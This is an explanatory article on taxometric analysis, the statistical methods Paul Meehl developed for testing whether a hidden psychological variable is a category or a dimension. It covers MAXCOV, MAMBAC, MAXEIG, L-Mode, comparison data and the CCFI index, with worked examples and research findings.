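# Taxometric analysis: testing whether a hidden variable is a category or a dimension

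## What does it mean for a hidden variable to be a category or a dimension?

Taxometric analysis is a family of statistical procedures for testing whether people differ in kind or in degree on an unobserved variable. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, began developing it in the 1960s, and psychologists have since applied it mostly to mental disorders and personality. Researchers start with several measurements of the same people, such as scores on symptom questionnaires, and look for signs of two separate groups in how those measurements relate to each other.

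Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, illustrate the contrast with animals and with height. Dogs and cats differ in kind, with no series of intermediate animals between them. Tall and short people differ in degree, so anyone who wants to call some people tall has to choose where to draw the line. Nobody needs statistics to settle either case, but depression is harder. A clinician with a diagnostic manual sorts patients by whether they have the disorder, while a researcher with a questionnaire records how severe each person's symptoms are. Depressed people may form a distinct group, as the clinician assumes, or everyone may lie on one continuous scale, as the researcher assumes, with the diagnosed patients near the top.

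Depression is a construct, which is a variable that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from measurements called indicators. A score on a scale of depressive symptoms is a fallible indicator of depression, because a person can sleep badly or lose weight for other reasons.

Ruscio and Wang explain that a study has more statistical power when its measurements match the structure of the construct, whether that is a category or a dimension, so a researcher who splits a true continuum into "depressed" and "not depressed" loses information. The structure also affects which causes are plausible, since many small influences that add up tend to produce a continuum.

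### The two hypotheses

Under the dimensional hypothesis, one or more continuous factors underlie the indicators and the population contains no latent (that is, unobserved) groups. In the simplest version there is one factor, F, and a person's score on indicator j is

xⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

where λⱼ, the loading, is the strength with which the indicator depends on the factor, and eⱼ is error peculiar to that indicator. The indicators correlate because they all depend on F. A construct with several factors is still dimensional. Depression might have one factor for mood and another for bodily symptoms, and people could occupy any combination of the two.

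Under the categorical hypothesis the population consists of two latent groups. Taxometric researchers call the members of the conjectured category the taxon and everyone else the complement, and they describe such a construct as taxonic. By convention the taxon is the group with the higher scores, as Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, notes. The share of the sample that belongs to the taxon is the base rate, P. The distribution of scores is then a weighted sum of two distributions, one for each group:

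f(x) = P · f_taxon(x) + (1 − P) · f_complement(x)

If the hidden variable is a category, the indicators correlate because membership in the taxon raises all of them. An indicator's validity is the distance between the means of members and nonmembers on that indicator, measured in within-group standard deviations.

The categorical hypothesis allows members of a group to differ from one another. Ruscio allows indicators to correlate along one or more dimensions within either group or both. Chihuahuas and Great Danes are both dogs despite their difference in size. Similarly, a depressive taxon could contain mild and severe cases, and people outside it could be more or less gloomy, so differences in severity among patients are not evidence against a category. But if people vary a great deal within each group and the groups lie close together, the categorical and dimensional hypotheses predict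 nearly the same data, and a sample of ordinary size may not be enough to tell them apart.

The categorical and dimensional hypotheses both concern the latent structure of the construct. Ruscio distinguishes this from the manifest structure of a data set, which depends on how researchers chose to measure the construct. A court that needs to classify offenders as psychopaths or nonpsychopaths can use a cutoff on a rating scale, even if psychopathy varies by degree. The court's records will then contain two groups created by the cutoff.

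### Why a histogram cannot decide

Two distinct groups can form a single hump when their scores are plotted together, so counting humps can miss a category. Statistics teachers have long used height as an example of two groups forming two humps. In a picture published in 1975, Brian Joiner lined up his students at Penn State by height, men and women together, and they formed two peaks. Several textbooks took up the example. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) checked it against American survey data in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* and found that it didn't hold. Among people aged 20 to 29, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75 inches. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with those values has only one hump.

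A theorem dating back to 1904 explains this. If two normal groups have the same size and the same standard deviation, their mixture has two humps only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. The proof relies only on the shape of the bell curve, which bends like a dome within one standard deviation of its mean and like a bowl farther out. If the means are 1.8 standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is 0.9 from each. Both curves are domes there, so their sum is too, and the mixture has a peak at that point instead of a dip. If the means are 2.4 apart, the halfway point is 1.2 from each, both curves are bowls, and a dip appears. The dip is slight at first. Schilling and colleagues calculate that the means would have to be about three standard deviations apart to produce a dip as deep as the one in Joiner's picture.

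Groups of unequal size must lie even further apart before a second hump appears, and the taxa that interest clinicians are usually small. According to Schilling and colleagues, a group that makes up 30 percent of the mixture must lie about 2.7 standard deviations from the rest. The same calculation for a group of 10 percent gives about 3.3. Clinical indicators seldom separate people that well. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment. Eleven of the studies reported indicator validity, and in nine of those even the best indicator separated the groups by less than 3.3 standard deviations.

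A depressive taxon of modest size would therefore probably appear in a histogram as one hump with a long upper tail. But as Ruscio points out, scores on psychological measures are often lopsided even when there are no groups, so the long tail doesn't establish whether a taxon exists either.

The opposite error, seeing two categories where there is one, is just as easy to make. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 male college students arranged by height, and their heights also seem to have two peaks. The students were measured in stocking feet, so the second peak could be due to chance but not to false reports. In another class, 77 men wrote down their own heights, and the histogram had a spike at six feet, apparently because men an inch or two shorter had rounded up.

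The wording of a questionnaire can make a continuum look like two groups. Suppose that depression is a normally distributed continuum and that a questionnaire has ten yes-or-no items, all worded so that a person of average depression is as likely to say yes as no. Each answer depends on the person's level of depression plus some noise. If level and noise contribute equally to the variance, every total from 0 to 10 is equally common, and the histogram is flat. If the level contributes four times as much as the noise, people somewhat below average say no to nearly every item, and people somewhat above average say yes to nearly every item. About 23 percent then answer yes to all ten items and another 23 percent answer yes to none, so the histogram has a tall peak at each end even though there are no groups. Items that ranged from mild complaints to severe ones would spread the same people out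 again.

### Why cluster analysis and factor analysis do not test the question

Each of these standard techniques assumes one of the two answers, although both seem to improve on the histogram by using many indicators at once.

Cluster analysis sorts people into groups by the similarity of their scores. In k-means, a common version, the researcher fixes the number of groups, say two. The program picks two provisional centers, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. It will produce two groups from any data, even a single normal distribution with no groups in it, which it splits down the middle. The means of the two halves lie 1.6 standard deviations apart on the original scale. Because each half is narrow, that amounts to more than 2.6 within-group standard deviations, which would look like excellent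 indicator validity. The halves will also differ on anything else that correlates with the score, so a researcher who tries to validate the clusters by comparing them on other symptoms will find differences whether or not the groups exist.

Some clustering methods choose the number of groups from the data, which is closer to a test of whether the groups exist, but still a weak one. Toffalini and colleagues cite simulations in which common clustering methods find too many clusters when the data are distributed as real psychological measures are. One likely reason is that many of these methods model each group as a normal curve, and two normal curves fit a single skewed distribution better than one does. In other simulations that Toffalini and colleagues cite, clustering failed to recover taxa that the researchers had built into the data.

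Factor analysis has the reverse problem. It explains the correlations between indicators by a small number of continuous factors, and it will find such factors even in data that come from two groups. Measurements of a mixed collection of cats and dogs, for example, would yield a factor of "dogness". Suppose two groups of equal size lie two standard deviations apart on every indicator, and the indicators are uncorrelated within each group. In the combined sample, any two indicators correlate at 0.5, because a person's group raises or lowers both of them together. A single continuous factor with no groups, and a loading of 0.71 on each standardized indicator, produces the same correlation, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A factor analyst who sees only the correlations will report one factor and a perfect fit in both cases.

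The overall correlations among indicators cannot show whether a hidden variable is a category or a dimension. Taxometric procedures test whether the relations among indicators change somewhere along the range of scores, as they should if a boundary separates two groups, or vary smoothly from one end to the other.

### Where the method came from

Meehl came to the problem through schizophrenia. In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *Schizotaxia, Schizotypy, Schizophrenia* (Meehl, 1962), he proposed that a mutated gene causes a subtle defect in how nerve cells control one another. He named the defect schizotaxia. In his theory, everyone who has it becomes a schizotype, a person with mildly disordered thinking, little capacity for pleasure, strong ambivalence and a fear of other people. Only schizotypes can develop schizophrenia, and most never do. A minority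 fall ill because of other inherited weaknesses and how their mothers treat them (psychiatry has since abandoned the idea that mothering is a cause). Meehl compared the healthy schizotype to a man whose genes give him high uric acid but who never gets gout.

The inherited defect is thus necessary but not sufficient for the illness. If most people in the category are well, a diagnosis of schizophrenia is a poor guide to who belongs to it. A patient's mother might carry the gene and show faint signs of it, but a family study would record her as unaffected. Meehl considered ordinary family studies impossible to interpret for this reason, and he called good indicators of the healthy schizotype the most important research need. Researchers usually judge an indicator by checking it against known cases, but here they had none. They had only signs such as odd thinking and social fear, which were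 all unreliable and matters of degree.

Three years later Meehl issued a technical report on that problem, *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* (1965). More reports followed until 1974. They had yellow covers, and according to Ruscio and Wang readers knew them as the "yellow monsters". In two of them Meehl and his coworkers tried the methods on a category that was not in doubt, by using answers to a personality questionnaire to identify people's sex. One 1974 report made a preliminary attempt to detect the schizoid taxon itself, whose existence later studies have disputed. The reports were working papers, and the University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics* (2014), an annotated list of Meehl's writings on the subject, warns of errors in them and marks two early attempts at a proof as invalid.

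In *Bootstraps taxometrics*, Meehl (1995) made the much broader claim that classification in psychopathology is a problem in applied mathematics and "not a matter of convention or preference". On this view, either two groups lie behind the correlations among a set of symptoms or they do not, and the committee writing a diagnostic manual cannot settle the question by agreement. Much can still be decided by convention. For example, a health service may need a yes-or-no rule for treating a condition that varies by degree, and Toffalini and colleagues accept that such a diagnosis can be useful for access to services even if it marks no natural boundary. Meehl based his case about structure on two procedures, MAMBAC and MAXCOV, which he proposed as independent tests for a taxon.

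## How do Meehl's procedures look for a hidden category?

MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance", needs three indicators. The researcher sorts people by their scores on one indicator, the input indicator w, and divides the people into windows, such as successive tenths. Within each window, the researcher calculates the covariance of the other two, the output indicators x and y. Covariance is the average product of two scores' deviations from their means, so it is a correlation that keeps the original units. The researcher then plots the covariance for each window, from the lowest scores on w to the highest, to form a curve.

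Ruscio explains the idea with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues, in a sample of equal numbers of men and women. Women on average have higher voices and score higher on sensitivity, but the example assumes that pitch and sensitivity are unrelated among women alone and among men alone. The researcher sorts everyone by height. The shortest tenth are mostly women and the tallest tenth are mostly men, so pitch and sensitivity are nearly unrelated within each of these groups. People of middling height are a mixture of men, who tend to be low on both measures, and women, who tend to be high on both, so the two measures covary. Plotted against height, the covariance rises to a peak in the middle and falls again, and the researcher can find the peak without knowing anyone's sex.

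### The algebra of MAXCOV

Suppose that a share p of the people in one window belong to the taxon and the rest to the complement. The covariance in that window is

cov(x,y) = p · cov_taxon + (1 − p) · cov_complement + p(1 − p) · Dx · Dy

where Dx is the taxon's mean on x minus the complement's mean, and Dy is the same difference on y. The terms with cov_taxon and cov_complement are nuisance covariance, the covariance that remains inside each group. The last term comes from mixing the groups. In a window with share p, the average member of the taxon lies (1 − p)Dx above the window's mean on x, and the average nonmember lies pDx below it. The same holds for y. Multiplying the deviations gives (1 − p)²DxDy for members and p²DxDy for nonmembers, and weighting these products by the size of each group gives p(1 − p)DxDy.

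In the 1965 report Meehl assumed that indicators are uncorrelated inside each group, which removes the nuisance terms. If Dx and Dy are the same in every window, the covariance then depends only on p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. (Nuisance covariance that is equal in both groups and all windows would raise the whole curve without moving its peak.)

The table below works this out for 1,000 people in five windows, with Dx = Dy = 2.

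| Window on w | People | Taxon share p | Covariance of x and y | Taxon members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 400 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 20 |
| Low | 240 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Middle | 160 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 80 |
| High | 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Highest scores | 100 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 95 |

### From the curve back to the groups

A researcher with real data sees only the number of people and the covariance in each window, and has to work backward to the rest. At the peak p(1 − p) is 0.25, so four times the peak covariance gives the product DxDy, here 4 × 1.00 = 4. The mixture formula for every other window is then a quadratic equation with p as its only unknown:

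p = ½ ± ½ √(1 − cov/peak)

When the covariance is 0.19, the square root is 0.9, so p is either 0.05 or 0.95. The researcher uses the smaller value for windows below the peak and the larger value for windows above it. Multiplying each p by the number of people in its window gives the number of taxon members there. In the table, these numbers add up to 330, so the estimated base rate is 0.33.

The same numbers also give the distribution of w among members and among nonmembers, and therefore an estimate of how valid the indicator is. If the indicators are independent within each group, Bayes' theorem can combine the estimates from all three into a probability that a particular person belongs to the taxon.

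The peak also marks the diagnostic cutoff that misclassifies the fewest people, which Meehl called the hitmax cut. If everyone above the cut is classified as a member, moving the cut up past a window reclassifies the people in that window as nonmembers. This corrects more errors than it creates as long as most of them are nonmembers, which means as long as p is below 0.5. Errors are therefore fewest where p reaches 0.5, in the same window where the covariance peaks.

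When the taxon is small, this window lies far to the right. Ruscio notes that in a sample with 10 percent men, the tenth of people in the middle of the height range would still contain far more women than men, and the peak might come only in the ninth or last tenth. If it comes in the last one, the curve climbs and never falls. If the groups are normally distributed and two standard deviations apart, and the taxon makes up 10 percent of the sample, the hitmax cut lies slightly above the taxon's mean, so a diagnosis based on it would miss more than half of the members. It is still the cut with the fewest errors, because a lower one would take in too many nonmembers.

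### Why a continuum gives a flat curve

If one continuous factor F underlies the indicators, there are no groups to mix. The output indicators still covary within a window, because w is fallible and people with the same score on it differ somewhat in F. The covariance equals the product of the two loadings and the variance of F inside the window. When F and the errors are normally distributed, that variance is the same in every window, and the curve is a horizontal line above zero. (Skewed scores can tilt the line.)

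This gives MAXCOV an advantage over factor analysis, which can't distinguish a single factor with loadings of 0.71 from two equal-sized groups whose means are two standard deviations apart. With standardized indicators, MAXCOV produces a flat line at 0.25 for the single factor and a curve that peaks at 0.5 and falls to near zero at both ends for the two groups.

### MAXEIG

With more than three indicators, MAXCOV produces many curves, because each curve uses one input and only two outputs. Five indicators give 30 curves. MAXEIG, short for "maximum eigenvalue", uses all the indicators except the input as outputs at once, so five indicators give five curves.

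In each window, the researcher tabulates the variances and covariances of the output indicators, then replaces the variances on the diagonal with zeros, because a variance includes error peculiar to one indicator and doesn't show how indicators relate to one another. The researcher then calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the indicators rise and fall together as a set. The largest eigenvalue is 3 if four outputs all covary at 1.00, as in the evenly mixed window above, and 0.57 if they all covary at 0.19. As in MAXCOV, a category therefore produces a peak, and a continuum produces a roughly flat line.

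MAXEIG also uses overlapping windows. *The classification of eating disorders in China*, a taxometric study of patients, used 100 windows, each sharing 90 percent of its people with the next. For a sample of 1,000, that means about 92 people per window. Dividing the same sample into 100 separate windows would leave ten in each, too few for a stable covariance. The overlap makes the curve smoother, but neighboring points are no longer independent, so a few unusual people can raise a whole stretch of it.

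### MAMBAC

MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") needs only two indicators, an input and an output. The researcher sorts people by input score, places a cut near the bottom, and subtracts the average output score below the cut from the average above it. The researcher then moves the cut up and repeats the calculation. Ruscio and Wang advise keeping the first and last cuts a fixed number of people from the ends, since otherwise an average could depend on two or three scores.

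If there are two groups, and the output is unrelated to the input inside each of them, the difference at any cut is

Dy × (taxon share above the cut − taxon share below the cut)

When the cut is near the bottom, the people below it are nearly all nonmembers and those above it are almost the whole sample, so the difference is about Dy times the base rate P. When the cut is near the top, those above it are nearly all members and those below it are almost the whole sample, so the difference is about Dy(1 − P). A cut near the boundary between the groups separates them best and gives a larger difference, so the curve is an arch that peaks near the hitmax cut. Meehl long wanted to prove that the peak falls exactly at the hitmax cut, and the two early proofs that the University of Minnesota list marks as invalid were attempts to show this.

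Dividing the curve's height at the left end by the sum of its heights at both ends gives another estimate of the base rate, P. If the curve starts at 0.4 and finishes at 1.6, P is 0.2. A small taxon therefore produces an arch that is much higher on the right.

The curve is bowl-shaped for a normally distributed continuum. A cut in the middle compares the upper and lower halves, which both include many people close to average. A cut near the top compares a few extreme people with everyone else, and the difference is larger. The table below gives the values to expect in a very large sample from each of the two populations that factor analysis cannot distinguish. All indicators are standardized, and the columns show the percentage of people who score below the window or cut.

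| | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXCOV, two groups | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| MAXCOV, one factor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MAMBAC, two groups | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| MAMBAC, one factor | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.09 |

These are unusually favorable conditions, with equal groups, good indicators and no sampling error. Even so, the MAMBAC arch for two groups is only about 30 percent higher in the middle than near the ends.

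### L-Mode and MAXSLOPE

L-Mode, short for "latent mode", uses factor analysis instead of windows or cuts. The researcher factor-analyzes all the indicators, estimates each person's score on the first factor, and plots the distribution of those scores. Two humps count as evidence for a category, and one hump counts as evidence for a continuum.

A histogram of factor scores can reveal two groups that a histogram of one indicator would hide under a single hump, because a factor score combines several indicators and their errors partly cancel out. Suppose five indicators each separate two equal groups by 1.5 standard deviations and are uncorrelated within the groups. Any one of them would show a single hump, since two humps require a separation of more than two standard deviations. The average of all five separates the groups by 1.5 × √5, or about 3.4 standard deviations, and has two clear humps.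 The gain is smaller if the indicators correlate within the groups.

*Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, a methods paper from educational research, points out that the positions of the humps also give a base rate. Factor scores average zero over the whole sample, so if the humps lie at −0.5 and 1.5 and each marks the mean of its group, a quarter of the people must belong to the upper group.

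MAXSLOPE needs only two indicators and plots the average of one against the other. The plot is a straight line for a normally distributed continuum, but with two groups it is steepest where the cases change from mostly one group to mostly the other. Grove (2004), in *The maxslope taxometric procedure*, showed that for most distributions the steepest point differs from the hitmax cut.

### Finding men and women in a questionnaire

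For their trials on biological sex, Meehl's group used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire of true-or-false statements. Meehl, Lykken and colleagues (1969), in *Identifying Latent Clinical Taxa, III*, tried a simpler technique that assumes each sex's scores on a single scale follow a normal curve. Golden and Meehl (1973), in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa, IV*, tried MAXCOV on the answers of 1,105 patients, 430 men and 675 women.

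They first had to build three indicators. A factor analysis of the 60 items in one MMPI scale gave clear sets of items on masculine and feminine interests, but these separated the sexes by only about one standard deviation, which Golden and Meehl's simulations had suggested was too little for MAXCOV. The items within each set were too similar to one another. So they searched all 550 items in the questionnaire for the 60 on which men and women differed most, and divided these into three scales of 20. On these scales the sexes were about 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations apart.

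MAXCOV then did well without any information about the patients' sex. On all three scales, the covariance peaked exactly at the true hitmax cut. The estimated share of women was 57, 57 and 60 percent, against a true figure of 61. Golden and Meehl used the estimates to guess each patient's sex and were right for 86 percent of patients. A standard discriminant analysis, which uses the patients' actual sex to find the best weighting of the three scales, was right for 91 percent.

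The result is less impressive as evidence that MAXCOV can discover a category. Golden and Meehl chose the items by comparing men with women, but a researcher looking for schizotypes has no known schizotypes to compare with everyone else. They also assumed that there were two groups and tested only whether MAXCOV could describe them. On one of the three scales, the curve hardly had a peak. The covariance was 4.54 at a score of 6, reached its maximum of 4.62 at a score of 9, and was 4.39 at a score of 11. Someone who didn't know that the sample contained two sexes could easily have called that curve flat. Golden and Meehl recommended smoothing such curves in later work.

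The forerunner of MAMBAC mostly failed in the same data. Its difference between means should have been largest near the hitmax cut, but it tended to fall as the cut moved up, and the best result was a bump of about 0.02 points. Golden and Meehl traced the failure to correlations within each sex. Among the women, for example, average scores on the second scale rose from 7.7 to 12.0 as scores on the first increased, contrary to the method's assumption that they stay level. MAXCOV worked better because sorting people by one scale removes much of what the other two have in common, which leaves less nuisance covariance inside a window than in the whole group.

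*Men and women are from Earth* (2013) later applied modern versions of the procedures (MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode) to stereotyped hobbies and to physical measures such as strength and body dimensions, to validate the method before turning to psychological differences. Both sets of measures came out as taxonic by sex.

### Consistency tests instead of significance tests

Without known cases to check a result against, psychologists would usually use a significance test, which checks whether the data depart from a model by more than chance allows. Meehl rejected this approach in the 1965 report because no real indicators are exactly uncorrelated within groups. The model is therefore certain to be somewhat wrong, and a large enough sample will always reveal the error. He wanted to know whether the estimates were good enough to use. Experienced clinicians' estimates of the share of schizotypes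 among psychiatric outpatients ranged from 10 to 90 percent, so a method that narrowed that range would be useful even if it was off by several percentage points.

In the trial on biological sex, Golden and Meehl tested whether the distributions that MAXCOV estimated for men and women matched the real ones. A significance test rejected the match for both sexes on all three scales, even though the estimated base rates were within about four percentage points of the true ones.

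Meehl proposed consistency tests instead. The researcher estimates the same quantity in two or more ways that could disagree, and trusts the result only if the answers are close. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, compared this to how chemists know Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. They have about a dozen independent ways of estimating it, and the answers agree without anyone running a significance test on them. Predicting that estimates will agree on a number is also riskier for a theory than the usual prediction in psychology that one group will score higher than another, which many rival theories would also make.

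One such test compares the measured covariance of x and y in the whole sample with the value the two-group model predicts. If there is no nuisance covariance, that value is P(1 − P)DxDy. In the example with 330 members among 1,000 people, it is 0.33 × 0.67 × 4, or about 0.88. MAXCOV estimates P and DxDy from the separate windows, so the predicted value won't automatically match the measured one. A measured covariance of 0.9 would fit the model, but 1.6 would mean that something is wrong with the model or the estimates.

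Meehl and Golden tested four consistency tests on 600 simulated samples, 25 for each of 24 combinations of sample size, base rate, separation and correlation within groups. They counted a sample's estimates as accurate if base rates and classification rates were within 0.10 of their true values, and means and standard deviations were within one point on the scale. The estimates were accurate for 372 samples and inaccurate for 228. The consistency tests flagged all 228 samples with inaccurate estimates as suspicious, along with 36 of those with accurate estimates.

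The simulations also help show how far apart the groups must be. With 1,000 people, groups of equal size and no correlation within them, MAXCOV was nearly always accurate when the means were 1.5 or 2 standard deviations apart, and the consistency tests raised no false alarms. At one standard deviation, the estimates were still nearly always accurate, but the tests cast doubt on 15 of the 25 samples. At half a standard deviation, the estimates were poor and the tests flagged every sample. Even in favorable conditions, then, researchers seem unable to count on a clear answer once the separation falls to about one standard deviation.

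But these simulations did not test whether the method can tell a category from a continuum. All but one of the 24 combinations contained two groups, and in the exception the indicators were unrelated to each other, so there was no continuous factor either. The perfect record shows that the tests can detect bad estimates when a category exists, but not how often a real continuum would pass them.

The tests can also reject nearly correct estimates of a real category. Golden and Meehl's estimates for their men and women were nearly right, but when they applied a version of the total covariance test, P(1 − P) had to be 0.535 to fit the data, and its maximum is 0.25. The three scales correlated at between 0.27 and 0.53 within each sex, which added to the total covariance.

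Another popular test compares estimates of the base rate, but these can agree even when there is no taxon. With three indicators, MAXCOV gives three curves and MAMBAC six, and each curve gives one estimate. As Ruscio describes the reasoning, the estimates should cluster around the taxon's true size if one exists, and otherwise there is no single value for them to cluster around. However, a normally distributed continuum gives a symmetrical MAMBAC bowl, with both ends at the same height, and the base-rate formula then returns 0.5 for every pair of indicators. Ruscio asks researchers to show that a consistency test distinguishes categories from continua and adds something to the evidence already in use, and to provide an objective rule for interpreting it. Researchers have checked few of the proposed tests in this way.

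Reading a curve by eye is subjective. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, which used MAXSLOPE as a consistency check, had 24 people judge the shape of its curves without knowing the study's design or hypotheses. More recent studies mostly score their curves against simulated comparison data.

Agreement between procedures is also weak evidence if they do nearly the same calculation. With three indicators, MAXEIG has only two outputs and therefore one covariance per window, and the largest eigenvalue is the size of that covariance. MAXEIG then differs from MAXCOV only in how it forms the windows, so a chance bump in one curve will appear in the other. Ruscio and Wang report that the two also give very similar results in simulations, and researchers now choose one or the other. Ruscio groups MAXSLOPE with them. MAMBAC and L-Mode differ more from MAXCOV,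 so a typical study combines both of them with either MAXCOV or MAXEIG.

Even MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode are less independent than the methods for estimating Avogadro's number, which use different experiments. All three analyze the same people's answers to the same questions, so an unusual sample or a badly worded questionnaire can affect them all at once. Ruscio and Wang therefore recommend repeating the analysis in samples from different populations and with different measures of the construct.

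## How is a result scored, and how often is the score right?

Until the 2000s, researchers scored a taxometric curve by looking at it. From the mid-1990s they could compare it with model curves that Meehl and Leslie Yonce had made from 700 artificial data sets of known structure. If the curve looked more like the peaked model curves than the flat ones, the researcher would report a taxon.

The model curves came from normally distributed data, but symptom scores are usually lopsided. Lopsided scores can make a MAXCOV curve climb at the right-hand end even if the construct is a continuum. A small taxon produces a climb in the same place, and researchers could not use the model curves to tell which explanation was right. Each procedure was also run only one way to produce the model curves, so researchers who used different windows or cuts did not know how much that alone would change the shape.

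Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*, add that such a loose judgment invites confirmation bias, since researchers may see in a curve what they hoped to see. Reading curves by eye also held back research on the method, because testing how often a procedure gives the right answer means running it on thousands of artificial samples, and experts would have had to inspect every curve.

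### Comparison data

Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron (2007) proposed making new model curves for every study, from artificial data that resemble the study's own. The method has five steps:

1. The program builds a large dimensional population, in which continuous factors produce the correlations. It copies the number of indicators, the distribution of scores on each one and the correlations among them from the real data.
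2. The researcher sorts the real sample into a provisional taxon and complement, and the program builds a categorical population with two groups modeled on them.
3. The program draws many random samples from each population, all the same size as the real sample.
4. It runs the same taxometric procedures on the real data and on every artificial sample, with the same settings, and averages the curves for each population.
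5. It measures how far the real curve lies from the average dimensional curve and from the average categorical curve.

A researcher who studies a diagnosis can use the diagnostic criteria to sort people provisionally. If there are no criteria, the researcher estimates the base rate and assigns people by their total scores. With an estimate of 20 percent, the highest-scoring fifth of the sample becomes the provisional taxon.

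Both artificial populations resemble the real data in their histograms and correlations, but they differ in latent structure. If skewed scores make the real curve rise, they make the dimensional comparison curve rise too, so the researcher doesn't have to guess whether skew or a small taxon caused the rise. Studies that score their curves this way have reported far fewer categories than studies that judged them by eye.

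The routine is now standard. A 2025 study of compulsive video gaming, *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, used two comparison populations of 100,000 simulated people for each procedure and drew 100 samples from each.

### The Comparison Curve Fit Index

The distance between two curves is a root-mean-square distance:

Fit = √( Σ (y_real − y_comparison)² / N )

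Here y_real and y_comparison are the heights of the two curves at the same point, and N is the number of points. Identical curves have a distance of 0. The Comparison Curve Fit Index (CCFI) combines the distance from the dimensional curve with the distance from the categorical one:

CCFI = Fit_dim / (Fit_dim + Fit_cat)

The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) is 0 if the curve from the real data matches the dimensional comparison curve exactly, 1 if it matches the categorical curve exactly, and 0.50 if it is equally far from both.

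For example, Denson and Earleywine (2006), in *Pothead or pot smoker?*, analyzed a national survey in which 1,474 American cannabis users answered yes-or-no questions about seven symptoms of dependence. The real MAMBAC curve lay 0.08 from the dimensional comparison curve and 0.12 from the categorical one, so the CCFI is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 0.40. For MAXEIG the distances were 0.019 and 0.058, giving a CCFI of about 0.25. Denson and Earleywine wrote a year before the index existed and judged their curves partly by eye. They concluded that cannabis dependence is dimensional but found the MAMBAC evidence less clear. The two scores are consistent with this.

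A CCFI of 0.40 means that the real curve lies one and a half times as far from the categorical curve as from the dimensional one, not that there is a 40 percent chance of a category. The index does not measure how well either model fits. Distances of 0.08 from the dimensional curve and 0.12 from the categorical one give 0.40, but so do distances of 0.80 and 1.20. A researcher has to look at the graphs to notice when both models fit poorly.

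When a procedure gives several curves, the researcher can average them and calculate one CCFI, or calculate a CCFI for each curve and average those. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues tried both on 10,000 artificial samples, half categorical and half dimensional. With MAMBAC, averaging the curves first classified 94.4 percent of samples correctly, compared with 83.0 percent for averaging the CCFIs. With MAXEIG, the gap was at most 3.5 percentage points. Averaging the curves probably works better because chance bumps in single curves cancel out before the program measures any distances.

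### When is a score too close to call?

In *Comparing the relative fit of categorical and dimensional latent variable models*, Ruscio, Walters and colleagues (2010) used the CCFI to turn Meehl's idea of consistency testing into a fixed rule. The researcher averages the CCFIs from several procedures and treats a mean above 0.50 as evidence for a category and a mean below 0.50 as evidence for a continuum. This rule was right for 98.0 percent of 100,000 artificial samples, compared with about 92 percent for MAXEIG alone.

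Most studies also treat scores near 0.50 as ambiguous and draw no conclusion from them. When Ruscio, Walters and colleagues set aside mean CCFIs between 0.45 and 0.55, they excluded 5.2 percent of the samples, and accuracy on the rest rose to 99.4 percent. Without an ambiguous range, the rule made about 2,000 errors. The range removed 5,200 samples, of which the rule would have classified roughly 1,400 incorrectly and 3,800 correctly, so between two and three correct results were lost for every error avoided.

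Other researchers treat a wider range of scores, from 0.40 to 0.60, as inconclusive. Ruscio and Wang report that using this range eliminates most errors but leaves more studies without a conclusion. At a score of 0.45, the real curve is 22 percent farther from the categorical curve than from the dimensional one, and at 0.40 it is 50 percent farther. The MAMBAC result for cannabis dependence is dimensional under the narrow range but falls on the edge of the wide one. The mean for MAMBAC and MAXEIG, about 0.32, is dimensional under both.

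The ranges are also narrow compared with the chance variation in the index. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues estimated that the mean CCFI of three procedures has a standard error of about 0.044, so a study that scores 0.43 could easily have scored 0.47 with a different sample from the same population. They found that a range based on each study's own standard error worked no better than a fixed one, and worked worse with small samples and weak indicators.

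### The CCFI profile

The categorical comparison data depend on the provisional sorting, and a researcher with no diagnostic criteria may have little idea how large the taxon is. A CCFI profile removes the need to guess a single base rate. The program sets the base rate at 0.025, assigns the top 2.5 percent of scorers to the taxon, builds a categorical population and calculates a CCFI. It repeats this for every base rate from 0.05 to 0.975 in steps of 0.025, which gives 39 CCFIs to plot against the assumed base rate.

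If the construct is categorical, the CCFI should be highest when the assumed base rate is near the true one, because the artificial groups then resemble the real ones most closely. The program smooths the CCFI profile and uses the position of its peak to estimate the base rate. In 50,000 categorical samples, Ruscio, Carney and colleagues found that estimates based on the peak of the profile averaged over three procedures had a median error of 1.7 percentage points. The traditional MAMBAC formula, which uses the heights at the two ends of the curve, greatly overestimated the base rate in the same samples.

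The program also combines the 39 values into one score. The CCFI at the estimated base rate gets full weight, and the weights fall linearly to zero at base rates of 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.25, for example, the CCFIs at 0.125 and 0.625 both get half weight. This score was right for 98.2 percent of the 100,000 samples from 2010, and for 99.5 percent of those left after the researchers excluded the 5.7 percent with scores between 0.45 and 0.55.

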